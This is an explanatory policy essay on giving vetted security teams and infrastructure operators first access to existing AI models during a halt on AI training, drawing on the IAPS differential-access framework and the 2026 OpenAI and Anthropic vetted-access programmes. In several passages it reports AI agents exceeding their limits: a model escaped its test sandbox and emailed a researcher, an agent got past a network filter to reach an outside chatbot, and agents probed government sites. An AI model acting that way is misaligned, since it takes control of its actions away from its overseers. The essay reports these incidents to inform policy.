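# Giving defenders first access to existing AI models during a halt on AI training

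## What a training halt stops and what it leaves in use

A training halt is a rule or decision that stops the training of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company can adopt one, a government can impose one, or many countries can agree on one by treaty. By itself, a halt leaves already trained models in use, and some of those models are very good at finding flaws in software. One way to reduce the downsides of a halt would be to give the most capable of them to vetted security teams and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water utilities and hospitals, before the public can use them. People who write about halts say little about defenders' access, and those who write about such access mostly assume that training continues, so the case for combining the two rests largely on reasoning from separate work on each.

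### Models and software flaws

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a vast quantity of text and computer code, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The result is a base model, which developers train further in post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Post-training can make a model better at security work, and it also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

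Inference means running the finished model, which computes a response to a user's task while its weights stay fixed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. The weights of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of a cheap portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has much more control, because customers must send it their requests, and it can check their identities, refuse some requests and close accounts.

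A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. For example, a program might set aside memory for a name of 100 characters but never check the length of what it receives. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to make the computer run their own instructions. That input, or a program that produces it, is an exploit. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, and in this case it might be one line of code that rejects long names.

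Attackers and defenders both look for software flaws, such as a missing check, whether to exploit them or to patch them. Defenders often write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and serious. A model that reads code well enough to find such flaws is therefore useful to both groups. Training it to refuse suspicious requests helps only partly, because an honest tester and a criminal may send identical requests. Much then depends on who learns of a flaw first. An attacker can use an exploit at once, while a patch protects a machine only after someone installs it, so defenders need a head start to keep up.

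### What halt proposals allow

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Like Barnett, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. They want to keep anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until someone knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

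By Scher and colleagues' estimates, that ceiling is low enough that it would have been illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, since a cap on computing power alone does not stop models from improving, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

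The draft would allow existing models to stay in use, so far as they are safe. To enforce the halt, authorities would locate the world's AI chips and move any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors there would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. If they could not tell the difference, the halt would have to cover nearly everything the chips do.

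Barnett builds on the same draft and is more explicit about the limits of what is permitted. He would allow inference on existing systems because he judges that they are not "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers systems that could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help someone develop a system that could, or be modified to do either. If a developer trained such a model, governments would have to monitor inference as well, either by looking for forbidden workloads such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or by confirming that chips run only approved models. The monitoring would have to include small clusters, since a few processors are enough to run the model. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a state could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Barnett concludes that restraining training is far easier than restraining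 inference.

This is a persuasive argument for acting early, but it helps less with models that already exist. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in the company's own risk framework. A government that took this evidence seriously could well decide that Astra meets Barnett's definition. The general permission to run existing models would then exclude the models that defenders most want. This is an inference from the definition, and Barnett does not draw it.

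He describes a last resort in which states that distrust the monitoring might power down their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would hurt defenders more, because it would give up the benefits of inference altogether. Vetted access during an international halt therefore depends on the parties being able to check, to one another's satisfaction, what the chips are doing.

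Defenders may want a version of a model with extra training in security work, or one that refuses less, and producing either can take post-training. Whether a halt permits this depends on how the rule counts training. If the limit applies to all the training a model has ever received, even a small further run on a model already past 10^24 operations breaks it. If each run counts separately, a modest one may be allowed. Barnett thinks a halt should permit some training, for instance runs with small budgets or runs confined to narrow and safe domains. Security is narrow but hardly safe, since the same training would make the model a better attacker. A strict rule could also keep developers from using post-training to repair a model's safeguards when users find ways round them. A halt meant to help defenders would therefore seem to need a written exception for such work and someone to police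 it, though this is an inference and does not come from any of these drafts.

Scher and colleagues list empowering defenders early among the alternatives to a halt, along with licensing AI developers and racing ahead of rivals, and hold that only prevention is acceptable. They may well be right about a superintelligent system. But the models already on companies' servers pose a different problem, and for those models a halt is compatible with empowering defenders.

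### When the dangerous model already exists

A treaty can take effect on a fixed date, while other schemes begin when a model fails a test. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that each developer test its frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research and development if a model fails. Other developers would hear of the result and pause related work. All of them would analyse the capability, take precautions, and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

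When a model's test results trigger a training halt, that model already exists, and someone has to decide who may run it. If the test measured cyber capability, the model failed by showing that it can find and exploit vulnerabilities, an ability defenders could also use. The developer could withhold the model from everyone, but then defenders could not use it to find flaws, while other developers or thieves might still obtain the same capability. The developer could also release it to everyone, including attackers, or give access only to a limited group whose identity and purpose it has checked. A rule that only forbids training leaves this choice to the developer by default.

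Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026, when no halt was in force. According to The Next Web, its model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in internal testing, some of them missed by decades of human review. Anthropic judged the model too powerful for public release and gave it to roughly 50 vetted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. During the same testing, an early version broke out of its enclosed test environment, reached the internet and emailed the supervising researcher about it.

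That episode suggests that vetting users addresses the danger of people misusing a model but does much less to stop a model from exceeding an honest user's instructions. The second danger is greater for an operator of pumps or ventilators than for a software company with a good laboratory. How compatible a halt is with defenders' access therefore depends on why the halt began.

### The pauses of 2026

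No government has imposed a general halt on AI training. The closest cases are pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic, each covering part of one company's work. Most of these pauses followed misconduct by the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own).

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first pause to July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's post that day cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's cyber capability, which makes this pause the closest case so far to one prompted by what a model can do to software.

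The second pause followed an escape on September 20. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报), describes how an agent in a training sandbox got past a weak filter on the internet's address-lookup system and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and any inference involving tools on its newest generation of models. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running as before. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives October 1 as the end of the pause.

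So this pause stopped some inference, but only inside the company. OpenAI kept selling its older models as usual, but nobody, including its own researchers, could use the most capable ones. On September 28 OpenAI also postponed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence helps in a search for vulnerabilities, but the risk of unauthorised behaviour would still have given a hospital good reason to decline early access to the model.

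Anthropic first paused training in the summer. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also notes that both companies were by then releasing some models to selected partners first.

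Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued for a slower pace across the industry. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which followed on November 30, he still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He announced two measures that press reports partly conflated, though they differ considerably for defenders.

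Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of the weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's current models remain available. The security work also matters for defence, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without being vetted.

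The other measure concerns models that Anthropic has already trained. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had paused the "general release of new frontier models" until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for signs of abuse. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

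Vetted users keep the models they already had. Three weeks before the essay, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented a single model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. It is not publicly settled whether those organisations also get newer models during the release pause. The word "general" leaves room for it, but neither *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Johnson and Nolan, 2026) nor *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that any vetted organisation has received one. An exception would fit the stated reason for the pause, because weak misuse classifiers matter less when the company knows who is using the model.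 The restriction on Anthropic's own staff suggests there is no exception, at least for the model it covered.

Amodei's proposals for legislation contain the same ambiguity. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety. Blocking training would leave defenders with the tools they have, but blocking deployment could take a finished tool away from them. Security firms were frustrated when Anthropic disabled two models in June after a White House directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

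He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model may help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. He intends the wait to slow the use of AI to improve AI. Vetted defenders could have the new model while its developer may not yet use it to push capabilities further, though this is an inference from his proposal and not part of it.

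### What defenders would lose

The pauses of 2026 slowed so little that they are weak evidence of the losses a long halt would cause. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models the same delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and finds that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he thinks slightly too low. Amodei is considering one company's commercial position, while Lifland is estimating when the capability arrives, which is nearly on time because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland's measure is the relevant one for software defence, and by that measure defenders have lost almost nothing. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed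 by an internationally agreed slowdown lasting many years, and over such a period the loss could be large.

A training halt leaves unrepaired the software vulnerabilities that a stronger successor to existing models would have found for defenders. If the halt holds, attackers don't get the successor either, which reduces the loss because a flaw that nobody can find does no harm. The loss becomes serious where attackers can find the flaws anyway, through human skill, a model trained in breach of the halt, or a stronger model after the halt ends.

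The proposal would make up part of this loss with existing models. During the halt, developers and governments would give the most capable ones, including those they keep from the public, first to vetted security teams and infrastructure operators. These defenders would use the time to find and patch the vulnerabilities such models can find before attackers have anything comparable. Policy researchers call this kind of arrangement differential access, though they did not design it for a training halt. The repairs might also affect how long the halt lasts. Finke counts society's resilience to AI-enabled cyberattacks among the kinds of progress that could justify relaxing the limits on training.

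## Proposals for giving defenders capable models first

The first model to reach a given level of skill is expensive to train, but matching it gets cheaper every year, so restrictions on a dangerous capability work only for a while. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can hope to track the few developers at the frontier but cannot permanently stop a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from spreading. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

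Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a new capability spreads. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can use the best models to build defensive tools. They can also warn infrastructure operators and plan the recovery from large attacks, neither of which requires a model. The buffer is therefore a broader idea than the defenders' lead, which is the time between vetted defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from AI that has spread, since controlling its development gets harder as the number of developers grows.

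Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying the spread for a time and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She does not discuss training halts, but her argument implies that a halt would delay the spread only if it bound the developers who would otherwise catch up. If the leading company stopped and its rivals carried on, comparable models would arrive just as soon.

### The differential access framework

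Toner leaves open who should get a restricted model and what they may do with it. The most detailed answer is *Asymmetry by Design*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in May 2025, eleven months before Project Glasswing. IAPS complained that developers base release decisions on how criminals might misuse a capability and rarely consider whether important defenders could adopt it safely.

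IAPS proposed three approaches, which get stricter as capability rises. Under Promote Access, for lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model widely and encourages defenders to use it, such as by offering discounts or early versions. Under Manage Access, for medium risks, the developer also checks users' identities and gives different users different permissions. Under Deny by Default, for the highest risks, only a few defenders get access, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments. Even then, IAPS wants the developer to find a way to pass the benefit to defenders.

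To choose among the approaches, a developer works through six steps. It assesses the model's cyber capabilities, sets a goal, selects defenders who could achieve it, and settles on an approach. It then plans the organisational side, such as pricing and technical support, and finally builds the technical controls. For the assessment, IAPS borrows a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models:

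| Level | Skill the model shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A technical non-expert, such as a software developer who knows little about security |
| 2 | An apprentice with one to three years in security |
| 3 | A practitioner with three to ten years |
| 4 | An expert |
| 5 | A state with moderate resources |
| 6 | A state with ample resources |

The developer scores the model separately in several areas, including gathering intelligence, writing malware, breaking in and staying hidden afterwards. The model's overall score is the highest of these. This cautious rule can overstate the danger, because a model that is very good at staying hidden but cannot break in is of limited use to an attacker. IAPS accepts capability as a rough stand-in for risk because a proper estimate would also have to include attackers' resources, the cost of using the model and the damage attackers could do.

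IAPS also scores defenders on criticality (how much depends on them) and maturity (how securely and quickly they could adopt the model). Keystone defenders, whose security work protects many others, score high on both. Examples are Apple, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and government cybersecurity agencies. Many power and water companies are critical but not mature. IAPS calls them low-maturity critical actors, and they are also known as trailing-edge organisations. Independent researchers and academics are "force multipliers", which are mature but less critical and have lower priority than the other two groups. All users should have a clean record, reasonable security and some means of supervising the model. Trailing-edge organisations often don't meet these requirements despite their high priority, so IAPS would reach many of them through their suppliers.

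Its sample tiers for Manage Access show how much permissions might differ. Keystone defenders get the full model with minimal safeguards, and may use it to automate operations that would be plainly malicious if others ran them. Smaller security firms and researchers may use it to write exploits that prove a vulnerability is real, but not to plan an attack campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against requests that could help attackers as well as defenders.

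IAPS then sketches four schemes, which could run side by side with models of different strength:

| Scheme | Approach | Who uses the model | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security firms | Promote Access | Many established vendors and startups | Build tools for operators, for example to detect intrusions |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted researchers | Find flaws in open-source software and write exploits to prove them, while filters block such requests from other users |
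| Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of keystone defenders | Find and fix flaws in their own products, ideally before release |
| Attack testing as a service | Deny by Default | Only the developer or a government | Imitate a state's attack on a client and report the weaknesses |

Attack testing avoids giving clients access to the model, but they have to open sensitive systems to the tester. If the tester is an intelligence agency, clients may fear that it will keep the flaws it finds for its own use. For early access in general, IAPS suggests that developers agree on a standard period, perhaps 90 days, in which major software makers could use a new model to search their own products for flaws.

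*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a related proposal, in which developers would release attack capabilities in stages according to measured competence and confine the attacking agents to isolated replicas of real systems. They would also use those agents to train defence-only agents that are safe to release. If that worked, a hospital could use the defence-only agents without any vetting. However, a halt on training could prevent this unless the developer had already finished those agents.

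### A worked example

IAPS did not write its method with a halt in mind, so this example applies it to a hypothetical model. Suppose a developer finishes the strongest model in existence just before a halt takes effect. In tests, the model reaches level 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, level 3 at staying hidden and level 2 at gathering intelligence. Under IAPS's method, the developer must treat it as a level 5 model.

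That score can rise during the halt even though the weights stay fixed. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), sophisticated supporting software makes existing models more capable by giving them more computing power during use. IAPS cites an experiment in which better prompting and standard tools raised the success rate on a set of hacking exercises to 95%, from a previous best of 72%. The developer would therefore have to keep repeating the first step throughout the halt.

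Next it sets a goal, which might be to patch the flaws the model can find in operating systems, browsers and network equipment before attackers have an equally capable model. A specific goal like this makes the third step, selecting defenders, easier. The maker of an operating system easily qualifies. A water utility is critical, but it would struggle to secure its access or act on the results. It might also gain little from a search for software flaws. In all five infrastructure attacks that IAPS lists as examples, the main weakness was faulty configuration, such as a login without multi-factor authentication. An independent researcher may be highly skilled but is harder to monitor, and IAPS expects researchers to be among the first to lose access when a model's capability jumps.

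The fourth step points to Deny by Default, because IAPS reserves that approach for capabilities on the scale of a state's. IAPS also lets developers mix approaches, so the few direct users could still have different permissions. In the fifth step, the developer decides how to divide processing capacity among users. A halt may make more capacity available, since chips that would have trained a successor could run the existing model, to the extent that inspectors allow it.

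The last step is harder under a halt. The developer can require hardware security keys, log every session and, for the riskiest uses, limit access to secured terminals in controlled facilities. It would also want to remove abilities these users do not need, such as helping with biological weapons. IAPS names four methods: distilling a narrower model, disrupting the internal representations behind the unwanted ability, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and answers. The first three normally involve further training, which a strict halt might forbid. Filters would remain available, but IAPS considers them vulnerable to cleverly worded requests.

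The resulting list of users might look like this:

| User | Access to the level 5 model | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own testers | Full | Attack systems whose owners have agreed, and report the weaknesses |
| A few keystone defenders | Direct, under close monitoring | Find vulnerabilities in their own products, write exploits to confirm them and draft patches |
| Firms that protect utilities and hospitals | None | Receive relevant findings, and build tools with a weaker model |
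| Vetted researchers | None | Write exploits with a weaker model to prove flaws, but not plan attacks on named targets |
| Utilities and hospitals | None | Request attack tests, and receive warnings and patches |
| The public | None | Use older models with safeguards |

OpenAI faced a comparable decision in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which did reach the "Critical" level. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that the company gave some organisations a version limited to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. In November, OpenAI added a specialised model, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set.

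### Offensive overhang

IAPS argues that letting nobody use such a model for security work, as a cautious government might prefer, would create an "offensive overhang". Attackers could still get a similar capability by using open-weight models just behind the frontier, stealing the restricted model or building their own. Defenders by then would never have used anything like it and would not have fixed the flaws it can find.

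IAPS's argument assumes that AI keeps advancing, so how much of it applies during a halt has to be inferred. If only one company or country stops training, nearly all of the argument still applies, because developers elsewhere can catch up while the defenders' best model stays the same. A worldwide halt weakens the argument more, because large training runs become illegal. A rival state that wants an equally capable model then has to violate the halt, steal a model, or wait until better algorithms make it possible to train one in a permitted run. If the halt also restricts research, those algorithms will take longer to develop.

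Theft becomes more attractive during a halt because the top model remains the best in the world, whereas a stolen model would normally lose value within months as better ones appeared. Thieves also have the whole halt to steal it.

Some people suggest that defenders can always use the newest model against attackers who have the previous one. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. Under a halt, it stops working once attackers have a copy of the strongest model, because defenders have no better model to use.

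*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the release decision in which an AI lab moves first and a defender and an attacker then compete. The defender's success depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, however high both are. Equal improvements favour the attacker because patching takes more steps than attacking. Giving defenders the model first was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulated cases. These percentages deserve little weight because language models estimated the inputs, but the reasoning about the gap does not depend on them. That reasoning implies that halting frontier progress does not protect defenders if attackers are still catching up to the frontier.

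A serious argument against giving defenders access is that everyone who gets it becomes a target for people who want the model, as IAPS itself warns, so access could cause the leak that defenders are preparing for. To compare the two policies, let *p* be the chance that attackers get the capability during the halt if no defender uses the model, and *q* the extra chance that access creates. Let *H* be the damage attackers would do to unprepared defenders, and *h* the smaller damage to prepared ones. The expected damage is *pH* if the government denies everyone access and (*p* + *q*)*h* if it allows access. Access is better when *h*/*H* is less than *p*/(*p* + *q*).

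To take invented numbers, if *p* is 40% and *q* is 10%, preparation only has to reduce the damage by more than a fifth. If a strict worldwide halt and well-guarded weights lower *p* to 2% while *q* stays at 10%, preparation has to reduce the damage by more than five-sixths. The calculation leaves out attacks by people without such a model, which early repairs would also help to prevent. It does suggest that the case for giving defenders access is strong under the partial halts that seem most likely, and much weaker under an effective global halt. Under an effective global halt, attack testing as a service is a reasonable compromise, because it adds few users and so keeps *q* low.

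### From managing access to promoting it

Two of the researchers behind the framework, Ee and Kraprayoon, returned to it in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), two months after Project Glasswing began. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure the disease. They credit Anthropic and OpenAI with thinking about access, but find that neither has a concrete strategy for using it to protect the organisations that most need protection.

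In 2025, IAPS proposed promoting access mainly to lower-risk capabilities. Ee and Kraprayoon now hold that restrictions must be paired with efforts to promote access, even for the most capable models. Someone has to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools that a hospital or water company can run, and deliver those tools to the defenders. They want a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into use. IAPS's companion memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, proposes that governments test models, fund defensive research and help public bodies adopt the tools, among other measures.

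The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached much the same view in July 2026. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that frontier models are powerful tools for defenders when trusted access comes with rapid prioritisation and effective repair. It warns that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

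Ee and Kraprayoon also cite China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years. Vaccination of vulnerable older people stayed low, and many died when the policy ended. Ee and Kraprayoon use the example to warn about restricted access. They don't extend it to a training halt, but it applies at least as well there. A halt could bring several quiet years in which nobody feels much urgency about repairs, and then end with the release of a stronger model that the world has done little to prepare for.

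### Narrow and broad access

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed mainly about how many defenders should get a powerful model. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the programme for Mythos, that it hoped to release similar models widely eventually, but first wanted safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Starting with a small group seemed sensible because its members' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can reach.

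A week later OpenAI announced that it was expanding its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as verified identity, to determine who qualifies, and automated checks to replace most case-by-case decisions.

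OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a small approved group. The company argues that attackers already use weaker models effectively and that comparable capability will almost certainly spread worldwide. It adds that security depends on banks, cloud companies, local governments and many others, so equipping only a few large companies would leave most defenders without the models. OpenAI calls its alternative "controlled acceleration", under which vetting and monitoring get stricter as a model becomes more powerful or refuses fewer requests. OpenAI sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in broad access, but that does not make its point about the number of defenders less valid.

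*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds a scientific reason for giving a wider group access. When many organisations use a model on different kinds of software, they have more chances to report results that others can reproduce. When access is limited to a closed group, outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's claims.

The value of a restriction depends largely on which attackers it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes estimating, before a release decision, how many attackers would gain the capability only through easy public access and how much harm they would do. It also proposes counting the burden on defenders, including how often the provider's controls block legitimate work and how long an exception takes. A state with strong models of its own loses little when an American company limits access, while a criminal who relies on public models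 may lose a great deal. Either company can exclude that criminal if its vetting works. The companies therefore disagree mainly about how reliably they can vet thousands of people, and OpenAI most needs to provide evidence for its confidence in automated checks.

In practice the two positions have moved closer. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests, to a limited group of vetted users. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a three-tier programme to qualifying security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of its tiers.

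A halt would strengthen the case for giving a small group of defenders access first and widening it later. As software makers patch the flaws that a fixed model can find, the model becomes less useful to attackers, and the developer can safely give more people access. IAPS envisages this widening, but without a halt each stronger model finds new flaws and the process has to begin again. New software would still bring new flaws during a halt, so the danger would shrink but not disappear. Access could also stay restricted for as long as the halt lasts if general release has to wait for better safeguards and the halt forbids the training needed to improve them.

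### Costs of restricting access

IAPS acknowledges that checking applicants, reviewing their permissions and watching for misuse takes a lot of administrative work, which can delay legitimate defenders. To monitor use, the developer may also want to inspect information that a security firm has promised its clients it will keep secret. Encryption methods that allow some checks without revealing the data might help, but they would need further development.

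Restrictions may also reduce innovation. Independent researchers and small firms have contributed much to security, partly because the field has a tradition of openness, and they are the easiest to leave out. Ee and Kraprayoon add that secrecy makes it hard to verify a developer's claims about its own model, and that delays keep the model's other benefits from the public.

Unequal security is the drawback with the best evidence so far. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Some of the benefit spread to other companies, because outside researchers who sell their findings reported about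 half as many flaws in the code of firms with access and more in other companies' code. Mosk still concludes that the restricted release created a gap in software security between firms in different countries.

IAPS fears a similar gap between rich and poor organisations, and notes that favouring some defenders over their competitors could raise antitrust problems. Such gaps ordinarily narrow as newer models overtake the restricted one and the public gets something just as good. A halt on training would prevent this, so organisations left out at the start could stay behind for years unless the access rules also specify when and how the group with access will grow.

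## How a vetted-access program works

Safeguards against attackers also hinder honest work, because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can serve either purpose, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges. With vetting, the developer knows more about who is asking and can let a model answer a verified security tester more freely than it would a stranger.

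### How the two main programmes grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. The rules prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. In April the company added tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber available to users in the highest tier.

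By June OpenAI also had GPT-5.5-Cyber, intended for authorised offensive work such as simulating attacks and writing exploits. Members with ordinary trusted access got GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards, for tasks such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Everyone else could use the standard version to review and patch code. In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of its Daybreak programme: Daybreak Blue for most defenders, and Daybreak Red for those who need to attack systems to test them.

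Anthropic chose the first partners itself, giving Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 of them in April. In June it announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group added industries that were largely missing from the first, including power, water and healthcare, and many members maintain software that other organisations rely on. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

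That criterion excludes nearly every security professional, and Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Those outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which in July still covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Since October the programme has also included Mythos, and Glasswing members are moving into its highest tier without being reviewed again for current models.

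### Checking identity

Suppose a small firm does penetration testing for hospitals, simulating attacks on their networks with their permission, and wants to use Claude Mythos 5.2 for this work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires the firm's legal name, address and business registration number. The administrator who applies also needs a passport or other official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie, which makes it harder to use someone else's document.

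Honest applicants give up some privacy when they prove their identity. The requirement is probably hardest on independent researchers who publish under pseudonyms or don't want to show their passport to a foreign company. OpenAI also reviews each applicant's identity, intended work and ability to strengthen security more broadly. It warns that buying its products does not guarantee approval.

An identity check establishes who is responsible for an account, but it doesn't show what that person will do, and it doesn't help if someone steals the account later. Both companies therefore also have rules on account security. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1. A hardware key is a small device that the user needs in order to log in, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone.

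Software that sends requests to a model usually proves its identity with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic's basic tier, Defense Access, currently requires organisations to replace these keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From December 15, 2026, the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys, and users will need a login method that resists phishing.

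The penetration testing firm wants a higher tier, so it must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network connections. Anthropic's software can enforce the rules on keys. Background checks are harder to verify from outside, so the firm's attestation about them mostly gives Anthropic grounds to act if it turns out to be false.

### Proving defensive work

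Applicants for Defense Access only have to describe their security work, but Red Team Access, the tier for offensive testing, requires evidence. A testing firm can offer a recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability, membership of a recognised association of incident response teams, or an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with offensive security certificates, publishes information about its services, and supplies a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months.

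Hospitals and utilities with their own testing teams have to show that they have a security programme, such as by holding a recognised certificate or having run a scheme that pays outside researchers for a year. Operators of critical infrastructure may instead point to their sector's security obligations. This helps a poor utility that has a legal duty but no certificates, though it still needs its own testing team. If it relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply instead.

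These checks favour people with a public record. A security newsletter, AppSec Santa (2026), describes a researcher whom Claude blocked and Anthropic approved about three hours later. It suggests that Anthropic looks for published work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or credited vulnerabilities. It also considers the original block correct, since the model could not identify the user. A three-hour delay is minor, but someone equally skilled who has published nothing might find it harder to get approved.

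Evidence of skill is weak evidence of good intentions. An offensive security certificate shows that its holder can break into systems, but a capable criminal can do that too. Credit for reporting a vulnerability is better evidence, because the researcher had something valuable to an attacker and disclosed it. But a researcher with a good record may still take a bribe, and an approved team may later hire someone untrustworthy.

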